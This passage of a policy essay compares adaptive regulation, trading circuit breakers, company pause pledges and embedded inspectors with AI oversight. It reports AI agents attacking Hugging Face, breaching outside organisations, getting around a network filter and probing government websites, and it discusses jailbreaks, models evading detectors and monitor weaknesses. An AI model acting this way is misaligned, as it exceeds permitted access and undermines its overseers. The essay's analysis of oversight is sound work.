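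Even so, the crop was still 80 percent effective at preventing root injury in 2016, down from 92 percent in 2005, according to field trials in ten states described by Iowa State University. The trials also showed that many farmers were buying protection they didn't need. About half of the maize in Indiana, Michigan and Ohio had the rootworm trait from 2014 to 2016, while the most profitable share would have been 18 percent. Planting that share would have saved farmers there \$99 million a year. The trait is hard to avoid because seed companies usually bundle it with other desirable ones.

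One farmer's interests can also conflict with those of farmers as a group. David Hennessy, an economist quoted in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025), points out that each grower ignores the harm that increasing pest resistance does to others. The EPA leaves seed companies to check whether their customers plant refuges. A farmer who fails to comply two years in a row can lose access to the seed, but the company loses a sale if it enforces this rule.

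The EPA's *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance* now requires companies to investigate every report of unexpected damage, instead of sampling a few populations from random places. If tests confirm resistance, companies must treat affected fields within half a mile, for instance by switching to soybeans for a season. This is sensible because the beetle hardly moves. But the agency didn't hold its expert meeting on the problem until 2013 or propose the framework until 2015, six beetle generations after resistant beetles first appeared in fields. It was even slower with moths. The American cotton bollworm was resistant to its first toxin by 2002, but the EPA didn't convene the panel behind its latest rules for such pests until 2018, and it finished those rules in 2021.

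### Setting the duck season

The EPA mostly revised its rules after they had failed. Under adaptive management, an agency treats a rule as a forecast, monitors the result and revises the rule on a schedule. The best working example is the regulation of duck hunting in the United States. Biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting adds to duck deaths or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway. Each side wanted different limits, and nobody could settle the argument, which came up every year when the limits were set.

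In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service stopped trying to settle it in advance. For mallards in the middle of the continent, it adopted four models, which combined two views of hunting deaths with two views of how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Each model began with an equal weight. Every year the agency uses each one to predict the next spring's population, and pilots and ground crews then count the ducks. If $w_i$ is the weight of model $i$ and $L_i$ the probability it gave to the count that actually came in, the new weight is

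$$w_i'=\frac{w_iL_i}{\sum_j w_jL_j}.$$

For example, if two models had equal weights and one gave the observed count a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.1, their weights would become two-thirds and one-third. The agency then chooses among a few fixed packages, from a closed season to a liberal one, based on the number of mallards, the number of ponds on the Canadian prairies and the current weights. Along the Mississippi, the open seasons range from 30 days with three ducks a day to 60 days with six. The aim, also fixed beforehand, is to allow the largest long-term harvest without letting the population fall too far below a target.

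The opponents could still disagree about ducks as long as they agreed on how the next count would affect the decision. The scheme has lasted three decades. Biologists have learned less about hunting from it than its designers hoped, because the recommendation has been the liberal season in nearly every year since 1997, and the effect of a limit that seldom changes is hard to measure.

Ducks are also an unusually easy case. One agency sets the limits, it had forty years of counts when it started, and if hunters kill too many birds in one autumn it can shorten the next season. Other attempts have gone badly. In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Martin Westgate and colleagues (2013) found 1,336 articles on the subject, but only 61 claimed to report adaptive management in practice. Those 61 covered 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Some managers may adapt without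 publishing anything, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone learned from a project if they can't examine its data.

### Five programmes out of thirty-two

Regulators of health, safety and the environment do not do much better. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and gathered new evidence for that purpose. Of the 32 rule-review initiatives they identified, only five met both conditions. These covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. Since the search started from initiatives already described as reviews, planned review must be rarer still among rules in general.

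McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the 32, either because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or because nothing of substance had changed as a result. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence, and others did the reverse. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used those studies to adjust a rule.

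The air pollution programme is the most complete of the five. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, outside specialists check the summary, and only then do policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research effort on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. The early limits applied to all suspended particles, including visible black smoke. As evidence grew that smaller particles do more harm, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. If it had only adjusted its original limit, it would have kept regulating the wrong range of particles. However, the EPA often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits.

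McCray and colleagues found two features that set the exceptions apart. Planned review came from outside the agency, usually from Congress, in the cases where they could trace its origin. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are also separate from those who decide on the rule, which makes it harder for an official to adjust the science to fit a decision already made.

Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid planned review. Writing new rules already takes up their budgets, and a firm may hesitate to spend money complying with a rule that could soon change. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. Still, treating a rule as permanent has a less obvious drawback, because people have little reason to fund research on a question they consider closed. The idea of planned review also extends beyond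 American agencies. McCray and colleagues point to a similar provision in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and a 2016 conference described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) considered the approach for self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

### AI rules with a dial

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI requires "continually updated guidance", because constraints that suited a system early on may stop working as the system and its environment change. They derive this mainly from the definition of open-endedness and cite only a few incidents in support. The history of Bt crops makes the claim more credible, and also shows that a control can itself cause the change that defeats it. Similarly, a developer who trains a model against a detector of bad behaviour rewards the model both for behaving well and for misbehaving in ways the detector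 misses.

One partial remedy, modeled on the refuge, is to keep some tests and monitors out of training, so that models face no pressure to get past them. The parallel is loose, because AI models don't interbreed, but the rootworm's history shows how such a measure could fail. If every company gains a little by training against the reserved tests, and nobody checks, the tests will gradually stop working.

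The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows for some revision. If training a general-purpose model used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The European Commission can amend this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, which they can extend to six. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models. As in the five American programmes, one body assesses the evidence and another decides, but the Act sets no date for reconsidering the threshold. A general review of the Act is due by August 2029 and then every four years.

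How much a fixed threshold slips depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every $m$ months, then after $T$ months a developer can match a model that once stood exactly at the threshold with only

$$2^{-T/m}$$

of the original computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that $m$ was about eight months for language models. At that rate the fraction is about a third after one year and 1/64 after four, so the equally capable model would be far below the line. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, which helps if it knows about the model. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware pushes more and more ordinary models above the line, so it isn't even obvious in which direction the number should move. As with smoke and fine particles, the better revision may be to measure something else.

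The Act's largest revision so far has been a delay. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's main reason was that companies needed technical standards in order to comply, and these weren't ready. Executives of dozens of European companies had also asked for a two-year delay. The postponement resembles the American reviews in which officials changed a rule without new evidence about its effects, because duties that haven't started can't produce such evidence.

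A review every four or five years may be enough for air pollution, where a large health study takes years. Duck hunting seasons are revised once a year, which is as often as ducks breed. Important new frontier AI models appear months apart, so with a four-year review cycle, even more generations would pass between revisions than passed for the rootworm under the EPA's rules.

Revision can be faster, as with the Federal Reserve committee that McCray and colleagues mention, which meets eight times a year to set American interest rates. Legislators gave the committee broad goals and let it choose the rates. But it has monthly figures on prices and employment that nearly everyone accepts, just as the duck managers have their spring count. AI regulators have no comparable series. They rely largely on tests that the companies run, and new models may recognise those tests or become too capable for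 them. A legislature that wants AI rules to stay current would therefore have to pay for independent measurement as well as fix the dates of review, as Congress did for airborne particles. Judging by the American record, neither the agencies nor the firms they regulate are likely to ask for such measurement.

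## Halts triggered by a threshold: trading halts and company pause commitments

A stock market can crash faster than a committee can meet, so exchanges use circuit breakers, rules fixed in advance that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges adopted theirs after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6 percent on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force pointed out that parts of the market had stopped functioning anyway, and argued that planned halts would be better than halts caused by chaos and system failure. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which American exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, recounts what happened next.

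### Seven, thirteen and twenty percent

The current American rule, in use since 2013, follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. If the index closed at $C$ the day before, a threshold of $d$ halts trading when the index reaches $C(1-d)$. For a close of 6,000, the levels are:

| Level | Fall since the previous close | Index value | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 percent | 5,580 | Trading in all stocks stops for 15 minutes |
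| 2 | 13 percent | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 3 | 20 percent | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt the market once a day, and neither applies in the last 35 minutes of trading. A computer system checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a level. After a 15-minute halt, each stock's main exchange holds an auction among the waiting orders to find a price at which trading can restart.

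The exchanges took 25 years to arrive at these numbers. The 1988 rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was 12 percent at the time. But a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in early 1997, and by that October 350 points was only 4.5 percent, a fall the Dow had reached on 11 days since 1945. The rule halted trading for the first time on 27 October 1997. Prices kept falling after the restart and hit the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, found little evidence of a shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

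Those were too loose for the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., short of the 10 percent trigger. Even if it had reached the trigger, the rule then allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. At about 2:45, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused one heavily traded S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Prices recovered within minutes, which suggests that the pause helped but doesn't prove it.

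Regulators responded by approving the present levels and adding limits, known as limit up-limit down, for single stocks. Exchanges now block trades outside a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, they pause trading in that stock for five minutes. This can stop a collapse in one company's shares even when the index barely moves.

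### Four halts in ten days

As COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the market's opening. The halt on 16 March came one second after opening, before most stocks in the index had completed their opening auctions. The index fell further after every halt but never reached the 13 percent level.

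The stock exchanges all halted trading on time. Staff at the futures exchange heard about the halt on a conference call and had to stop trading manually, so about 4,400 contracts were traded during the delays. Price swings subsided after trading resumed, and the working group concluded from this that the halts had calmed the market. This evidence is weak, because swings often subside after a spike even without a halt, and the exchanges were judging their own rule.

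*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares more carefully, by setting the change in an affected group against the change in an unaffected one. Price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices grew immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose, and buyers came in for the stocks that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working before the halts. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the market would probably have been fine without them.

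### The magnet effect

A trading halt that investors expect may cause the selling it is meant to prevent. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt, so they have to hold their shares whatever news arrives. As the price nears the threshold, some sell to avoid this risk, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell. Traders call this the magnet effect.

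Chen and his co-authors then examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As Vereckey explains, they found that price swings grew at an increasing rate as the market approached the threshold, and that sharp falls became more likely. These results fit the model. However, a market close to the threshold has just fallen a long way, and such markets are volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect the breaker caused.

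The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reports the opposite for March 2020, when traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect. It noted that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching 7 percent, and that on other days it fell well past 7 percent after trading reopened. The falls past 7 percent are barely relevant to the theory, which predicts that prices will rush towards the threshold, not that they will stop there. All of this contrary evidence comes from a few days in one month.

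China had a worse experience with the breaker it introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. The market reached both levels on 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. Because the two levels were so close together, investors who missed the chance to sell before the first halt had good reason to sell quickly after it.

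Chen's advice is to set the threshold according to how much a market normally moves. Suppose that prices wander randomly during the day, and that a day's change has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The chance that the market falls by $d$ at some point in the day is then about

$$2\,\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$ percent, a 5 percent breaker would stop trading about once in 7,000 years. With $\sigma=2.5$ percent, it would do so about once a month. Real markets have many more extreme days than this formula allows, and the S&P 500 has fallen by 7 percent during a day 16 times since 1962. But the formula does show how a rare emergency measure can become a routine interruption when the market grows more volatile.

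### What a breaker needs

A trading halt depends on a quantity that someone can measure in real time, a threshold fixed beforehand, a party able to stop everyone, and a rule for restarting. Stock markets have all of these. Nobody disputes the value of the index, and the thresholds are public before trading starts. The exchanges also stop together, because if one halted alone, its sellers could go to another.

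Trading halts can have a simpler restart rule than a halt on AI could. Trading can resume after 15 minutes because the halt only has to give people time to think and find buyers. A dangerous AI model would be just as dangerous 15 minutes later, so a halt on AI has to end when someone has met a condition, as the biologists' halt of 1974 did.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that worked somewhat like a circuit breaker. It set levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

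Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). An exchange that halts trading while others stay open faces the same problem.

Anthropic (2026) also cited the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic also feared that no company could alone provide the safeguards needed for the highest levels, which the policy had left largely undefined. The revised policy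 replaces hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic says are not binding, and requires a report on risks every three to six months.

The old policy did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, and it says that in uncertain cases it took the precaution without waiting for proof. So an ambiguous threshold can still trigger a measure that the company can bear. A pause would have been a far greater burden, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels where it expected the most difficulty. Exchanges have also changed their thresholds several times, but they needed the SEC's approval. Anthropic could change its rule on its own. This seems a more serious weakness than the ambiguity, because a company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold could still choose to stop, but nobody could hold it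 to a pledge it was free to rewrite.

### Nineteen days without Fable

The US government has shown that it can stop a company quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had just released. No foreign person could use them without a licence, even inside the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality.

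Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not give details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026), it also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

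This halt was discretionary. The government used what the Harvard Law Review calls an "is informed" requirement, in which it tells a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. No one had announced a threshold beforehand, so Anthropic could not have known it was about to cross one.

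The halt ended through negotiation. Officials let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls four days later, after his department had assessed the "diversion risks now presented". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The government had no threshold for a halt in June, but it would have one if it adopted such a scale and said in advance which score would lead to a suspension.

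### The pauses from July to September

Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work. The halt that came closest to following a set rule was on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own risk framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the company's strengthened controls. The threshold existed beforehand, but OpenAI decided whether the model had reached it and which work could continue. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was at the critical level, and two days later it began a limited release with restrictions on the model's cyber abilities. Under this framework, crossing a threshold leads to stricter controls but not necessarily to a lasting stop.

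OpenAI's other pauses followed incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It reports in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. On 31 August it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

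On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves the restart to its own judgment.

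These pauses slowed the companies in a race, so they are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without being ordered to. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop if the warning were less embarrassing or a rival were about to overtake it. The incidents suggest a better trigger than a model's capability, which Anthropic found so hard to measure. A company can log every attempt by an agent to reach a network it has no permission to use, and set in advance how many attempts will halt training. An outside party would need to check the log, because a company close to the limit would have a reason to undercount attempts. The company might also rush to finish a run before reaching the limit, much as investors sell before a trading halt.

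## Inspectors inside the firm: banks, reactors and aircraft makers

An outsider checking a company's incident log also needs to be able to find out what the company left out. Regulators of American nuclear plants and large banks therefore use embedded inspectors, who work permanently inside the plant or firm they oversee. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI companies to give outsiders a similar role.

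### A desk at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and generally keeps at least two at each site. An inspector might start the day by reading the control-room log, sit in on the morning meeting, and then watch a test of an emergency pump. Federal rules entitle her to an office and to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and they forbid plant staff to warn one another that she is coming.

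She can't order the operators to turn anything off. She reports problems to the plant's managers and to her own superiors, and the NRC grades each one from green to red according to how much it adds to the risk of an accident. Worse grades lead to more inspections. The commission can order a shutdown, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987, after a tip-off that operators were sleeping on duty. Plant owners cover most of the NRC's costs through fees, but the NRC hires the inspectors and reassigns them after at most seven years.

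An inspector who is there every day can still miss what matters. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. Congress's auditors concluded that the NRC should have caught the corrosion. NRC staff had seen signs of the leak, such as clogged filters, without realising what they meant.

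Three federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve, place teams of examiners inside the big banks. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, describes their work in an opinion article that ran in Arabic in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Examiners meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow daily operations. They judge how well the bank's leaders manage risk, which takes more than checking that the paperwork is complete. They tell the bank in writing which problems to correct, and their agency can fine the bank, stop it from expanding or remove executives. The findings and the bank's overall rating stay confidential, so the public usually doesn't learn what the examiners knew until after a bank fails.

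### A recession on paper

The Federal Reserve also puts the largest banks through a stress test, which estimates what each would lose in an imagined crisis. In the 2024 test, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 36 percent and commercial property by 40 percent. The result determines how much capital (roughly, the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first) a bank must hold. If $k_0$ is its capital at the start, as a percentage of its assets weighted by risk, $k_{\min}$ the lowest point in the test and $d$ a year of planned dividends, the bank needs a buffer of

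$$b=\max(2.5,\ k_0-k_{\min}+d)$$

on top of a fixed minimum of 4.5 percent. A bank that starts at 12 percent, falls to 9 and plans dividends worth 0.5 needs a buffer of 3.5, or 8 percent in all. If it drops below that level, limits on dividends and bonuses apply automatically.

Hughes proposes a similar test for AI companies. Each would have to prove that its staff could override an AI system or shut it down if it had taken control of a power grid, a payment network or a transport system. The company would not see the scenarios beforehand. The Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios each February, although Hughes says it keeps them secret. Banks still can't do much to prepare, because the test uses their accounts from the end of December. The Federal Reserve long withheld the details of its models, but in October 2025 it proposed publishing those too. An AI company could train a model on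 a published scenario within weeks, so Hughes's test would need more secrecy than the banks' test has.

### Before and after the examiners left

Regulators send more examiners to riskier banks, so simply comparing banks with more and fewer examiners would make examiners look harmful. Economists have therefore looked for cases where supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' risk. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found one in 1983, when a federal office that supervised savings banks in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and the office took years to rebuild its staff. The rules stayed the same, but savings banks in the district grew faster, put more money into risky property and later failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. The change in lending is the more reliable result, because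 the collapse of oil prices in 1986 would have ruined some Texas lenders under any supervisor.

Beverly Hirtle and colleagues (2020) studied closer supervision, using records of how Federal Reserve staff spent their time. The five or so largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts get extra attention. Because some districts have bigger banks than others, the study could match banks that were among the largest in their district with similar banks elsewhere that were not. The banks with more attention made less risky loans, had steadier earnings and were hurt less by downturns, but grew as fast and were as profitable. The matched banks may still differ in unmeasured ways, but the result agrees with the one from Dallas.

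Inspectors who only visit can also have an effect. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The three later studied random inspections by the federal agency and found a similar drop in serious injuries, about 9 percent over five years.

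These harms are common and leave a record, but none of the studies measures whether an inspector prevents a catastrophe. An unsafe ladder is also much easier to recognise than a model that has learned to hide its mistakes.

### The auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how auditors behave when the firm they are checking hires them. Factories had to pay a state-licensed private auditor to measure their pollution every year. A factory could choose its auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations might lose the customer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, and half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Another team repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second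 year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the result doesn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

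A factory that saves $g$ by polluting and pays a penalty $F$ if an auditor reports it has a financial reason to pollute whenever

$$g>rF,$$

where $r$ is the share of violators that auditors report. Under the old system $r$ was at most 7/59, or about 12 percent, so a penalty would have had to be more than eight times the saving to deter anyone. Because the researchers changed assignment, pay and rechecking together, they couldn't fully separate the effects. But the state's licence had clearly not been enough.

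The same four economists also doubled government inspections at some Gujarat factories, assigning the extra visits at random (2018). Compliance barely improved. Inspectors had been better at finding the worst polluters when they chose which factories to visit. Random assignment seems to work well for matching auditors with firms but poorly for deciding where an expert should look.

### Thirty-one open findings

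The Federal Reserve had examiners assigned to Silicon Valley Bank throughout its rapid growth and collapse. The bank tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew \$42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

In a review published seven weeks later, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, wrote that supervisors had been slow to grasp the bank's weaknesses and then slow to make it fix them. In late 2021 they criticised its planning for a sudden loss of deposits but still rated it satisfactory. In August 2022 they lowered its rating for management and started drafting an enforcement agreement. When the bank failed, the agreement was unfinished and the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many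 as similar banks. Barr partly blamed a shift in policy after 2018, which had made supervisors reluctant to act without a lot of evidence.

A stress test would probably not have helped. Silicon Valley Bank wasn't due to take one until 2024, and the main test scenarios in those years were recessions with falling interest rates.

Examiners can also grow too close to a bank. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, led an internal review of the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, and one employee told his team they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Hughes notes that one of the three agencies limits a chief examiner to five years at the same bank, and suggests a limit of three years for AI because the technology moves faster. If three weeks is typical, rotation will help less than superiors who back examiners in disputes with the bank.

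### When the inspectors work for Boeing

Aircraft certification depends on people inside the manufacturer, most of whom are its own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets these employees approve designs on its behalf because it could not hire enough engineers to check every part itself. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this authority, and roughly 40 FAA staff oversaw them.

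The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development Boeing roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training still believed it was weaker and would rarely act. They agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about the software.

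In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators obtained, 39 percent of the respondents authorised to act for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in who holds these jobs and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. The FAA still delegates, but since a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, it has put more of its own inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited how many 737 MAXs the company can build each month.

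### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was playing a growing part in building its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

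He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misbehaviour. Current models can, so he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He doesn't propose to halt training. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
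2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other steps depend on the evaluators, because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei writes that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff.

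The comparison with bank examiners holds better for the evaluators' access than for their authority. A bank examiner is a public official whose agency can compel the bank to change. Amodei's evaluators would come from private organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and could only report what they found. They would have to rely on publicity, or on a regulator acting on the report, to bring about change. Even with legal powers, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors acted too late.

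Sam Altman of OpenAI called employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

### Six people at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

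Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that evaluators may not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. That deals with half of the problem in Gujarat, but Anthropic still chose METR and could choose someone else next time. Anthropic defends the arrangement by comparing the evaluators to bank examiners, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect.

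Six is also a small number. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says the bank comparison works against Anthropic, since large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. Suppose that the evaluators have time to read a fraction $s$ of the company's internal reports, chosen at random, and that $k$ reports mention the same problem. The chance that they see at least one is

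$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

If a small team reads 5 percent of the reports (an invented figure), it has a 64 percent chance of noticing a problem that appears in 20 reports but only a 5 percent chance of noticing one that appears once. The team can therefore find recurring problems more easily than a single alarming event, unless the company's staff tell it where to look. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR.

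OpenAI had already tried something smaller. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two worked under escort on computers that stayed in the building, and found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary and couldn't learn what had been redacted. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified that.

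On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" to models, code, training data and some researchers, and linked the work to the voluntary White House Accord it signed in September. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI authorises, and only about agreed models and periods. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

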